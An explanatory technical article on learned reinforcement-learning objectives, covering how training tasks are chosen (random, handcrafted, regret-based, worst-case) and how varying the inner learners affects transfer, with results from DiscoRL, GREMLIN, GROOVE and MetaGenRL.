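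Discovery starts with a randomly initialized meta-network, so the targets it gives the agents are useless at first. A large population of agents trains on these targets, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and backpropagates through a series of their updates to find how to change the meta-network.

The researchers discovered two rules in this way. Disco57 trained on 57 Atari games. Disco103 added ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. Because these additions were part of Disco103's training, its results there are not evidence of transfer:

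| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | In training: 13.86 | In training: similar |
| ProcGen | Unseen: beat published methods | In training: higher |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | In training: higher |
| Crafter (survival game) | Unseen: competitive | Unseen: human-level |
| NetHack (dungeon game) | Unseen: third on a 2021 challenge leaderboard | Unseen: higher |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | Unseen | Unseen: close to MuZero, a leading hand-designed method |

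The Atari figure is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. According to the summary, the score of 13.86 was higher than that of any earlier hand-designed update rule, but it was measured on the same games used to produce the rule. Disco57's results on ProcGen and NetHack are better evidence that the rule is general. On NetHack, for example, it used none of the special rewards and subtasks that people often design for that game.

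The best evidence that a broader training set helped is that Disco103 did better than Disco57 on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither rule had trained on. However, Disco103 had 1.8 times as many training environments, and the added ones were of different kinds. It also used 206 agents instead of 128, and about 1.9 times as much computation (2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, against 1,024 for 64). According to the project page, performance improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience, so all four could have contributed to Disco103's lead. To isolate the effect of using different kinds of environments, one could discover a third rule from a mixture of 57 Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 environments, with the same number of agents and the same computation as Disco57.

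Even training on 103 environments does not guarantee good performance on every type of problem. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, independently tested Disco103 on small tasks that each isolate one difficulty. One of these, DeepSea, tests exploration by giving a reward only after a long series of correct moves, and deeper versions require more moves. Disco103 solved depth 12 in 12 of 15 runs, while A2C and DQN (another standard algorithm) each solved it in 11 runs. None of the three reliably solved deeper versions.

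In a separate test at the same depth, Disco103 found the reward in 11 of 15 runs and A2C found it in all 15. By the end, Disco103's agents reached the reward 52% of the time, compared with 89% for A2C's.

Disco103's ranking varied on other tasks. It beat DQN by 0.94 to 0.77 in a version of the game Catch that never resets, but lost by 0.73 to 0.96 in a tracking task. Luo's environments were much smaller than those in meta-training, so the test changes environment size as well as the type of problem. Still, it shows why an average over many games is not enough to judge whether the training set covered exploration.

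### Random neural games

Computers can also generate whole games from random numbers. In *GREMLIN* (November 2026), the independent researcher Gaspard followed DiscoRL's procedure but replaced the video games with 16 environments made from random neural networks.

Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and exactly 128 steps per episode. One random network determines how actions change the state. A second, the anchor, picks a preferred action *a*\*(*s*) in every state, and a third, *f*, scores the state that follows:

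$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq a^*(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

The agent loses half a point whenever it departs from the preferred action, and gains or loses up to half a point depending on the next state. Purely random games are often useless for training, so Gaspard screened them. A game passed only if a version of DQN, trained on it twice, reliably beat both the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions. Gaspard took 16 of the first 48 games that passed: the eight where DQN had the largest advantage, four where it also beat the anchor, and four chosen at random.

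Meta-training used 225 million steps. Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best rule, roughly 150 times as many.

GREMLIN's rule closed about 95% of the gap between random play and DQN, averaged over the 16 training games. Gaspard then drew four of the 32 games that had passed the screen but were not used in meta-training. The rule closed 96% of the gap on those four, so there was no sign of overfitting to the training games.

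On six games designed by people, however, the rule did worse than DQN every time. The table gives average returns after four million steps. The last two columns apply the normalised score from the previous section, with 0 for the untrained rule and 1 for DQN:

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | DQN | GREMLIN, normalised | Disco103, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −82 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
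| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 188 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 297 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 409 | 0.49 | 2.87 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 389 | 0.37 | 1.17 |

GREMLIN averages 0.43 across the six games. This score can be compared with its 0.96 on unused generated games, because the untrained rule scored almost exactly the same as random play on the generated games. Almost all of the drop in score came from leaving the family of generated games rather than from moving to new games within it. Adding more games from the same generator may therefore do little to improve transfer to games like these six. But meta-training was also short, and Gaspard notes that the remaining gap to DQN could come from limited task variety, too little meta-training, or both.

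The generated games differ from the human-designed ones in ways that could explain the loss. They give a reward at every step and always last 128 steps, whereas an Acrobot episode can last 500 steps and an Atari episode 27,000 decisions. In Acrobot, the agent has to build up momentum by swinging a two-part pendulum until it reaches a target height, and it loses a point at every step until then. In many of the generated games, an agent may do well just by learning which action earns an immediate reward. GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the target in Acrobot after 500,000 steps, but four out of five had learned to do so after four million.

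These results come from a single discovery run, with two test agents per generated game and five per human-designed game. Individual agents' scores also varied widely around the averages. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's score, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule. But GREMLIN's average was higher than the untrained rule's on all 26 games tested, which would be very unlikely if meta-training had not improved the rule.

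Disco103's scores in the table show the limits of varying tasks alone. Its training set included Breakout, yet it barely beat the untrained rule on that game. Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the console's memory instead of images and trained for four million steps. DiscoRL's discovery process used image-based agents with lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps. The low Breakout score is therefore probably due more to the change in learner and training length than to a lack of task variety.

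### Random, handcrafted or existing tasks

No study compares random tasks, handcrafted tasks and existing games with the same learner, the same amount of meta-training and the same final tests. LPG, GREMLIN and DiscoRL differ in all of these, so we can't use their scores to rank the three sources. But the experiments suggest what each source is good for.

Random tasks are easy to generate in almost unlimited numbers, so training on many of them helps keep a learned reward or loss from overfitting to the peculiarities of individual tasks. Jackson and colleagues' correlation and GREMLIN's results on games not used in training both support this. Random tasks help much less with features the generator leaves out, such as delayed rewards in GREMLIN's case.

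Handcrafted tasks can cover problems that randomly drawn tasks miss, as the delayed chains did for LPG, but the designer has to know in advance which problems matter. Training on a set of five levels also does little to prevent overfitting to a peculiarity of one, because a large gain on that level can outweigh small losses on the other four.

Existing games have produced the strongest rules so far, and they contain combinations of problems that nobody had to list beforehand. They also require the most resources of any source, and the evidence covers a fairly narrow range of uses. DiscoRL's best results are on game-like environments with a fixed set of actions, and *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* does not establish that they extend to robotics.

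A sensible approach is therefore to list the problems that the target tasks pose, handcraft a few tasks for each, and generate more by random variation within each group. Drawing equally from the groups prevents the one whose tasks are easiest to generate from dominating the average. The designer can then hold out a whole group as well as individual tasks, since GREMLIN's results on unused games from its own family did not reveal that it would score lower outside it.

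With a fixed budget, the designer must also choose between training longer on the same tasks and adding new ones. Gaspard proposes testing this for learned update rules by comparing a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones. Goldie and colleagues ran a similar test when they improved an agent's instructions, giving every version 30 updates regardless of how many tasks it used. Going from one task to 30 raised the rating on hidden datasets by 102 points in the domains used for the updates and by 41 points in domains kept out of them. In head-to-head comparisons, a 102-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a 41-point lead to about 56%. The confidence intervals for the 41-point difference overlap, so the benefit outside the training domains is less certain.

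## Picking training tasks where the learned objective does badly

When the set of training tasks is fixed, inner learners may already do well on most of them late in meta-training, which leaves the outer loop little to correct. Screening tasks beforehand doesn't solve this. Gaspard screened each random game once, before meta-training began, so the selection could not change as the learned objective improved. The alternative is to keep measuring where the current objective fails and train more on those tasks.

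### Why the lowest return is a poor guide

The simplest way to find failures is to look for the tasks with the lowest return. Three invented grid levels, with returns between 0 and 1, show what goes wrong:

| Level | Learned rule | A2C | Best possible | A2C minus learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object next to the start | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Object behind a solid wall | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
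| Object at the end of a maze | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The level with the solid wall has the lowest return. No update rule can help an agent reach the object behind the wall, so the outer loop learns nothing from this level. Its return stays at 0, and it is selected again ahead of the maze, which has the second-lowest return but where the rule could improve a lot.

Regret avoids this by comparing the return with what a reference achieves on the same level. Behind the solid wall, the reference also scores 0, so the regret is 0. It is small next to the start, because the learned rule already does almost as well as A2C. The maze has by far the highest regret. Minimax-regret selection looks for the tasks with the highest regret while meta-training tries to reduce it:

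$$\min_\eta \max_T \left[ M_T(\text{ref}) - M_T(\eta) \right]$$

*M_T*(η) is the final return of an agent trained on task *T* with the learned rule, and *M_T*(ref) is the reference's return. The ideal reference is an agent trained with the best possible learned rule for that one task, but finding that rule for every task takes far too much computation. Methods therefore differ mainly in which reference they use instead.

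### How GROOVE selects levels

Jackson and colleagues applied this idea to learned update rules in a method called GROOVE (General RL Optimizers Obtained Via Environment Design). It trains the same kind of rule as LPG, on the randomised grid worlds described in the previous section, but changes how the levels are chosen:

1. A new agent starts its lifetime on a level. Half the time, the level comes from a buffer of up to 4,000 levels that had high regret. Otherwise it is a new random level.
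2. The agent trains with the current learned rule, and the outer loop adjusts the rule after every five agent updates. GROOVE runs 512 such lifetimes in parallel.
3. A second agent trains on the same level with A2C.
4. When the lifetime ends, GROOVE subtracts the first agent's return from the second's. Jackson and colleagues call the result algorithmic regret.
5. GROOVE uses this score to update the buffer, and a fresh agent starts on another level.

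Most earlier methods of this kind train a single agent, so they can estimate regret from one episode of play. A learned update rule can only be evaluated by training an agent with it, so each estimate takes an agent's full lifetime. Partly for this reason, Jackson and colleagues kept a buffer of random levels instead of training a second network to design levels. Training a second network had needed more samples in earlier work. Even with a full lifetime per estimate, meta-training took only about three hours on one graphics card.

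### Results on grids and games

The first experiment tested the score without the changing buffer. Jackson and colleagues trained one LPG rule to convergence, used it to score 10,000 unseen levels, and meta-trained new rules on the levels with the highest regret. They compared the new rules on MinAtar with the previous section's rules, which had been trained on random levels or on the five handcrafted ones.

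High-regret levels gave better overall results than random levels at every set size, and better results than the same number of handcrafted levels. But the advantage over random levels shrank as the sets grew. With up to 64 levels, high-regret sets gave better results on at least three of the four MinAtar games, but with larger sets each kind did better on two. This is probably because a larger set has to include levels with lower regret. The 64 highest-regret levels out of 10,000 are the top 0.6%, but a set of 1,024 includes roughly the top tenth.

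GROOVE, the full method with its changing buffer, also beat LPG on new grid levels. LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on almost three times as many levels as GROOVE did, while the two were about equal on the half of the levels where they scored highest. The comparison somewhat favors GROOVE, because it had trained on levels where A2C was ahead and the test measured returns relative to A2C's.

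The Atari results are stronger evidence, since neither method had trained on anything like those games. GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. A split this uneven would occur about once in 200 comparisons if the methods were equally good and the games independent, but the games are not independent. Each method used rules from the same five meta-training runs on all 57 games, so one lucky run could have raised many scores together. Both methods also scored below the best hand-designed algorithms.

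On four ProcGen games, GROOVE won on two, lost on one and tied on one. Jackson and colleagues chose these games because A2C could learn them, unlike most ProcGen games.

### When the reference is too good

In a grid world, the return of the best possible policy can be calculated exactly. When Jackson and colleagues used that return as the reference, the resulting rules did significantly worse on all four MinAtar games than those trained with A2C as the reference, even though A2C often falls short of the best possible return.

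They hypothesize that this is because the optimal policy doesn't depend on how long an agent can train. Suppose we add a fourth level, a very long maze where the learned rule and A2C both score 0 but the best possible return is 1. Its regret against the optimal policy is 1.00, higher than the 0.80 of the shorter maze, so it becomes the first choice. But if no update rule could train an agent to solve it within one lifetime, the level is as useless to the outer loop as the one with the solid wall.

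The regret we would like to measure lies between the two scores:

$$M_T(\text{A2C}) - M_T(\eta) \;\le\; M_T(\eta_T^*) - M_T(\eta) \;\le\; M_T^{\text{opt}} - M_T(\eta)$$

Here η\*_*T* is the best learned rule for task *T*, and *M_T*^opt is the return of the optimal policy. The first inequality holds if the learned rule can imitate A2C, as Jackson and colleagues say LPG can. Regret against A2C therefore underestimates how much the rule could improve, and regret against the optimal policy overestimates it. The underestimate worked better because it selects levels that a real algorithm has learned in the available time.

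Jackson and colleagues also tried PPO and a random agent as references. Both did worse than A2C on every MinAtar game, and the random agent did worse than PPO. PPO learned the grid levels less well than A2C, especially the difficult ones, so it was worse at identifying hard but solvable levels. It may also solve some levels using features that LPG cannot imitate. In the invented example, if the random agent scores 0.10 next to the start and 0 elsewhere, the regrets of the first three levels are −0.80, 0 and −0.20, and the impossible level again has the highest regret.

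The selection score is thus itself a proxy, and it can miss useful levels. If A2C and the learned rule both fail on a level, the regret is zero even if a better rule could solve it. In Luo's tests, for example, A2C could not reliably solve DeepSea, the exploration task, beyond a depth of 12. GROOVE would tend to pass over such levels, although they are where the rule's exploration most needs to improve. With a stronger reference algorithm, GROOVE would select more of them, but it could also select levels that the learned rule could never solve.

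### Cheaper scores and better searches

Some methods avoid the reference agent by estimating regret from the agent's own prediction errors, on the assumption that an agent with large errors still has something to learn. Jackson and colleagues tested two such estimates in GROOVE. They significantly beat random selection on only one MinAtar game, and one did worse than random on the other three.

Other systems do use prediction errors, though. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes how DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learns to adapt to new tasks within a few episodes, uses such errors to choose tasks for a buffer. The survey also describes a simpler filter for the same agent. The agent plays ten episodes of a new task, and so does a control policy that takes no actions. The task qualifies for training if the agent does neither too well nor too badly, its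 results vary enough between episodes to suggest learning, and the control policy does poorly. This removes many trivial and impossible tasks without estimating regret.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. It proposes a different score, Maximised Negative Advantage, which outperformed the existing ones in its experiments.

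A good score also helps little if the search never finds good levels. GROOVE can only keep levels that random sampling produces, and random grids are rarely mazes. *TRACED* (2025) describes several methods that search more actively. ACCEL makes small changes to levels that already have high regret, for example by moving a block. CENIE favors levels that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations as well as levels with high regret. ADD generates levels with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and uses estimated regret to steer it. These methods train agents, so it is an open question how much they would help a learned objective, for which every score requires running a full lifetime.

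### Training for the worst task

Instead of choosing which tasks to sample, the outer loop can change how much each one counts. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, did this for MAML, a method that learns starting parameters from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few steps. MAML minimises the average loss over the training tasks. The task-robust version minimises the largest:

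$$\min_w \max_i F_i(w) \;=\; \min_w \max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i F_i(w)$$

*F_i*(*w*) is the loss on task *i* after a model starting from parameters *w* has adapted to it, and the weights *p_i* are at least zero and add up to one. The two sides are equal because the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the task with the highest loss. Training starts with equal weights, then alternates between updating *w* to reduce the weighted loss and increasing the weights of tasks with high losses.

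Collins and colleagues tested this on fitting sine curves and on recognising handwritten characters. For the sine curves, 95 of the 100 training tasks had small amplitudes and were easy, while five had large amplitudes and were hard. The test covered the whole range of amplitudes. For the characters, each task was an alphabet, and the test used 20 new alphabets:

| Test | Average: MAML | Average: task-robust | Worst task: MAML | Worst task: task-robust |
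|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curves, 5 examples (error) | 1.02 | 1.09 | 3.89 | 2.82 |
| Sine curves, 10 examples (error) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| 5 characters, 1 example each (accuracy) | 93.5% | 93.1% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| 20 characters, 1 example each (accuracy) | 67.6% | 74.3% | 49.7% | 58.4% |
| 20 characters, 5 examples each (accuracy) | 80.0% | 87.6% | 67.9% | 78.2% |

On the sine curves, the worst error fell by about 28% and 35%. The average error rose by 7% and 17%, but the confidence intervals for the averages overlap. With 20 characters, the average on new alphabets also improved.

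But that last result may be due in large part to a difference in sampling. MAML sampled each alphabet in proportion to the number of 20-character sets it could form, which is about 138 billion for an alphabet with 40 characters and 53,130 for one with 25. MAML therefore trained almost entirely on the largest alphabets, while the task-robust version sampled every alphabet equally. Testing MAML with equal sampling would show how much the worst-case weighting added.

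Impossible training tasks are a problem for worst-case weighting too. The loss on such a task stays high, so its weight keeps growing until it dominates the outer loop's objective. Even when every task is solvable, *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) warns that the result may be highly conservative if the worst case is extremely rare.

### Training for the hardest few per cent

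A compromise is to maximise the average return over the worst tasks, for example the worst 5%. This average is known as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

$$\text{CVaR}_q(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ M_T(\eta) \,\middle|\, M_T(\eta) \le m_q \right]$$

A share *q* of the tasks have returns below the threshold *m_q*. The average return over these tasks is the ordinary average when *q* = 1 and approaches the worst case as *q* approaches 0. If 1% of the tasks are impossible, they make up a fifth of the worst 5%, which leaves four fifths for the outer loop to learn from.

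In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of training agents for this goal. The direct way is to run a batch of tasks and learn only from the worst 5%, which discards 95% of the data. It failed completely on simulated running robots. When the robots' mass varied, its average score on the worst 5% of tasks was 38, compared with 1,072 for VariBAD, the ordinary method it was meant to improve.

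Their second method, RoML, changes which tasks it samples so that it can learn from all of them. After each batch, it shifts the sampling distribution towards the 20% of tasks with the lowest returns, correcting for its earlier oversampling of hard tasks. In the robot experiments, 20% of every batch still came from the original distribution, which kept easy tasks in training.

RoML raised the average over the worst 5% in all 18 comparisons with the ordinary methods VariBAD and PEARL, although sometimes only from 1,140 to 1,141. The overall average rose in five comparisons and fell in the other 13. The price varied widely:

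| Robot and what varies | Ordinary method | Worst 5%: ordinary | Worst 5%: RoML | Overall average: ordinary | Overall average: RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1072 | 1259 | 1558 | 1581 |
| Cheetah, body | VariBAD | 835 | 935 | 1616 | 1582 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1283 | 1378 | 1645 | 1580 |
| Cheetah, mass | PEARL | 1115 | 1186 | 1726 | 1553 |
| Cheetah, body | PEARL | 800 | 808 | 1655 | 1437 |

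In the first row, both averages improved. In the last row, the average on the hardest tasks improved by 1% but the overall average worsened by 13%, a tradeoff few designers would accept.

These experiments trained agents and starting parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about learned objectives. Their method of choosing tasks would also apply to learned objectives, but RoML selects tasks by return, and some tasks have low returns simply because they are hard for any agent, such as making a very heavy robot run. For a learned objective, it would make sense to average regret over the worst tasks instead, so that a task counts as a failure only if a reference learner does better on it.

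### When scores go out of date

Which tasks are hard changes as the learner trains, so choosing them only once can hurt performance. Greenberg and colleagues tested a simpler sampler that ran 100 tasks at the start and used only the five with the lowest returns for the rest of training. In one set of environments, its average return over the worst 5% of test tasks was 1,340, compared with 1,536 for VariBAD, which had no special sampling, and 1,697 for RoML.

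Newer methods try to save computation by predicting which tasks are hard instead of running them all. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) introduced this approach, and *Fast and Robust* (2025) extended it. Both methods train a model on past tasks and losses, then use its predictions to choose the next batch. The approach assumes that a small update to the learner leaves the ranking of tasks by difficulty roughly unchanged.

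Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, argue that this assumption often fails, because an update can make a task that was harder than another become the easier of the two. They show that the average error of such a predictor is at most

$$\varepsilon + L s G$$

where ε is the error in reconstructing the current losses, *L* limits how quickly a task's loss can change as the learner's parameters change, *s* is the step size, and *G* is the largest possible gradient. More data reduces ε but leaves the second term as it is. Their solution is to train the predictor on pairs of consecutive batches, so that it learns to forecast the losses after the next update. They report more reliable estimates of difficulty and better performance in robot control and in training language models.

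The same reasoning suggests that outdated scores could be a bigger problem for learned objectives. If a score is *k* updates old, the second term of the bound grows to *kLsG*. In GROOVE, the outer loop updates the rule many times during the single lifetime that produces a score, and the score then gets older in the buffer. With 512 parallel lifetimes, half of them on levels from a full buffer of 4,000, each level would go about 16 lifetimes between scores if GROOVE replayed them all equally often.

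Noise adds to the problem because a buffer that keeps the highest of many uncertain scores will tend to include levels where the agent was just unlucky. Remeasuring the levels more often would help with both problems, and it need not double the compute. A2C's return on a level does not depend on the learned rule, so measuring it once with several seeds and storing the average is enough.

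## Training one objective on many different learners

An objective meta-trained on varied tasks can still depend on its inner learner. If every agent in meta-training has the same step size, network and learning algorithm, an objective that works only with that combination scores as well as one that works with learners in general. The natural remedy is to meta-train with different learners, so that an objective must work with all of them to score well.

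### How an objective comes to fit one learner

A case with one parameter and one update shows the problem. The parameter starts at 0 and should end at 1. The learned objective supplies a number *r*, and the learner multiplies it by its step size *a*, so the parameter moves to *ar*. The cost is the squared distance from the target:

$$C(a, r) = (ar - 1)^2$$

Suppose all learners in meta-training have *a* = 0.5. The best *r* is then 2, which takes them exactly to the target. But a learner with *a* = 1.5 overshoots to 3, where its squared error is 4. It would have done better without training, because its squared error at 0 is only 1.

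If meta-training includes both learners, the best *r* depends on how the outer loop combines their costs. The average cost is lowest at *r* = (0.5 + 1.5)/(0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.8, and the larger of the two costs is lowest at *r* = 2/(0.5 + 1.5) = 1. The table also shows the cost for a new learner with *a* = 3:

| Meta-training | *r* | Cost at *a* = 0.5 | Cost at *a* = 1.5 | Cost at *a* = 3 (new) | Training helps if *a* is below |
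|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, *a* = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Both, average cost | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 2.5 |
| Both, worst case | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |

The last column is 2/*r*, because a learner ends closer to the target than it started only if *ar* lies between 0 and 2. Training on both step sizes widened the range in which the objective helps and made the failure at *a* = 3 much smaller, but the new learner is still outside that range in every row.

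Including *a* = 3 in meta-training would help that learner but hurt the one with *a* = 0.5. The *r* with the lowest average cost over all three learners would fall to 0.43, raising the cost at *a* = 0.5 from 0.36 to 0.61. No single *r* suits every step size, but an objective that could observe *a* and supply 1/*a* would avoid the compromise.

Learners differ in how they explore as well as in step size. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward depended on how often the agent acted at random. A grid world from Zheng and colleagues suggests that a reward can also be closely fitted to a learner's habits. Two objects swap values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap, which made the agent's choices more random and helped it switch quickly. The best timing presumably depends on how fast the agent unlearns a habit, so a slower learner would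 need the negative rewards earlier, while a faster one would lose good episodes by exploring sooner than it needed to.

An objective can also compensate for what a learner cannot see or remember. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tuned a reward for an agent that could not see distant worms, and it gave a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently. An agent that could see farther would not need that bonus and might waste time on it. Architecture can matter too. An objective that gives feedback in only a few situations relies on the network to generalise to the rest, and networks do this differently.

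### Choosing the learners

The cheapest way to build a learner population is to copy one learner and change only the random seed. Other populations vary more:

| What differs between learners | Examples | Dependence it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights, random actions | On a lucky start |
| Hyperparameters | Step size, batch size, exploration rate | On one particular tuning |
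| Architecture | Width, depth, activation function | On how one network generalises |
| Algorithm | Q-learning, actor-critic methods | On how one algorithm uses rewards |

Training on many copies of the same learner makes meta-training less noisy, but the learned objective still depends on the settings the copies share. Suppose the parameter in the example starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and all learners have *a* = 0.5. The *r* that best fits a sample of *n* copies then varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.6/√*n*, which is 0.6 for one copy and 0.13 for twenty. Using twenty copies gives a more precise estimate of 2, but 2 is still the wrong value for a learner with *a* = 1.5.

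The type of objective limits which learners the designer can train it on. A learned reward works with almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm, but a learned loss or update rule replaces much of the algorithm, so the designer can vary mainly the architecture and the settings.

If the outer loop computes gradients through the learner's updates, those updates have to be differentiable. An evolution strategy avoids this requirement by making many slightly changed versions of the objective, training a learner with each, and moving the objective towards the changes that scored well. It needs only the final scores, so the learners can use any algorithm.

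But this approach can add noise. If each version of the objective trains a different kind of learner, one version may win because it got an easy learner. Giving every version in a round the same randomly chosen learner, and drawing a new one for the next round, would remove much of that noise.

The designer also has to decide how to weight the learners. In the example, the average did better than the worst case at *a* = 3, but the order reverses for a new learner with *a* = 0.25, which pays 0.64 under the average and 0.56 under the worst case. A bigger risk with worst-case weighting is a learner that hardly learns at all. If the population consists of *a* = 0.01 and *a* = 1.5, the two weightings give:

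| Weighting | *r* | Cost at *a* = 0.01 | Cost at *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Worst case | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Worst-case weighting gives up nearly all of the normal learner's possible improvement for a tiny improvement in the slow one. The slow learner causes the same problem as the impossible levels in the previous section, and the remedy is similar. Scoring each learner against an identical one trained with a hand-designed objective would give little weight to a learner that fails with both objectives.

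### MetaGenRL's shared objective

MetaGenRL, the method from Kirsch and colleagues whose transfer to new environments was uneven in the earlier tests, shares one learned loss among a population of agents. Each agent has its own policy, its own store of past experience, and its own critic, a network that estimates the return that follows an action. Meta-training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent acts in its environment and stores what happens.
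2. Each critic improves its estimates by an ordinary hand-designed rule.
3. Each policy takes one gradient step on the shared loss *L*_η.
4. Each critic rates the actions of the updated policy, and the chain rule gives the change in η that would have raised the rating.
5. The outer loop adds up these changes over all agents and updates η.

For agent *i*, with policy parameters θ_*i*, stored experience τ_*i* and critic *Q_i*, the steps from the third onwards are

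$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_i} L_\eta(\tau_i, \theta_i), \qquad \Delta_i = \nabla_\eta\, Q_i\big(s, \pi_{\theta_i'}(s)\big), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta \sum_i \Delta_i$$

where *s* is a state from the agent's experience and β is the outer step size. Because θ_*i*′ already contains a gradient, Δ_*i* is a second-order gradient, as in the method of Bechtle and colleagues. The difference is that a critic judges the update. Returns in reinforcement learning are usually not differentiable, but a critic's estimate of them is.

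The loss is a small recurrent network that processes an episode backwards. At each step it receives the reward, the action the agent took, the action the current policy would take, the time, and two estimates of future return. It averages over the parts of an action, so the same loss can train robots with different numbers of joints. It has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 in each agent's policy and critic.

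The learned loss is random at the start of meta-training and could damage the policies beyond repair. For roughly the first 2% of meta-training, Kirsch and colleagues therefore blended its gradient with the gradient from DDPG, a hand-designed algorithm, and gradually phased DDPG out.

This design needs relatively little experience because the loss can improve before any agent finishes training. Twenty agents took 600,000 steps each, for a total of 12 million. Evolved Policy Gradients, an earlier method that evolves a loss by training agents with it, did not find a good loss in a billion steps.

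### How many agents it takes

Kirsch and colleagues found that meta-training became less stable as they reduced the number of agents, and concluded that it needs at least 20 agents. They ran each population size only once, and they measured the stability of meta-training, not how well the finished loss trained new learners.

The 20 agents differed in their starting weights, their experience and, in most runs, their environments, but they all used the same network architecture and learning rate. The result is therefore evidence for using many copies of one kind of learner. Part of the benefit probably comes from averaging, because the average of 20 gradients with independent errors is half as noisy as the average of five.

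Adding environments and agents together brought no reliable gain. The table shows returns on environments left out of meta-training:

| Unseen environment | One training environment, 20 agents | Two, 20 agents | Four, 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2717 (Lunar) | 2363 | 2452 |
| Cheetah | 4366 (Lunar) or 3646 (Hopper) | 4160 | 3106 |
| Lunar | −62 (Hopper) | 18 | −148 |

The two-environment runs used the other two environments in the table, and the four-environment runs added two more simulated robots, Walker and Ant. Doubling the number of environments and agents raised the return by 4% on Hopper but lowered it by 25% on Cheetah and also lowered it on Lunar. A loss meta-trained on Lunar alone did better on both unseen robots than one meta-trained on four environments. Kirsch and colleagues also tried four environments with 20 agents and found no significant improvement on Hopper.

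One suggested explanation is that the loss receives no observations from the environment, so it cannot easily adapt to its current environment. Another is that the method's settings may have needed retuning for the larger population. The toy example fits the first explanation, because an objective that cannot distinguish its learners has to be a compromise between them.

### When to restart the learners

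MetaGenRL's agents keep training throughout meta-training, so none of them are new by the later stages. This probably explains why the loss became worse at training fresh agents on Lunar. Some of those fresh agents were stuck for a long time before they suddenly improved, and one never recovered from a poor start. Leaving out the four worst of 12 runs greatly reduced the variation. This is not a fair way to report performance, but it shows that a minority of runs caused most of the variation.

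Kirsch and colleagues suggest keeping policies from earlier in meta-training. The designer could also restart the agents at different times. With 20 agents and lifetimes of 600,000 steps, restarting one agent every 30,000 steps would keep their ages evenly spread without adding training steps.

In MetaGenRL, a restarted agent would also have an untrained critic, whose ratings would be unreliable early in training, when they are needed to improve the loss. Storing an early policy together with a well-trained critic might work better, but the critic would have to rate a beginner's actions accurately. No published work has tested any of these options with MetaGenRL.

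Zheng and colleagues restart each learner from a random policy at the beginning of every lifetime, and run 64 lifetimes in parallel. The learned reward therefore has to keep working for untrained agents throughout meta-training. However, agents must repeatedly relearn the basics, which is manageable in a small grid world but takes a lot of compute in a large simulation.

### Moving a learned reward to other agents

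An experiment in the same paper directly tested whether a learned reward still works with a different kind of agent. The agent moved around a room of five by five squares containing three objects, A, B and C. At the start of each lifetime, their values were drawn at random from the ranges −1 to 1, −0.5 to 0, and 0 to 0.5, respectively. A good agent tries A and C once each, keeps returning to the better one, and avoids B. The learned reward led agents to do almost exactly this.

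Zheng and colleagues then changed the agent in three ways, and the learned reward remained useful in every case. Some agents had reversed controls, so that "left" moved them right and "up" moved them down. Others had four extra actions for moving diagonally. A third group learned by Q-learning, although the reward had been meta-trained only with actor-critic agents.

With the changed controls, the same action has a different effect, so the environment's dynamics are different from the agent's point of view. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. Two methods that transfer a policy, RL² and MAML, did badly with reversed controls because their policies had learned to use the original ones. Neither method could be used with the extra actions or with Q-learning.

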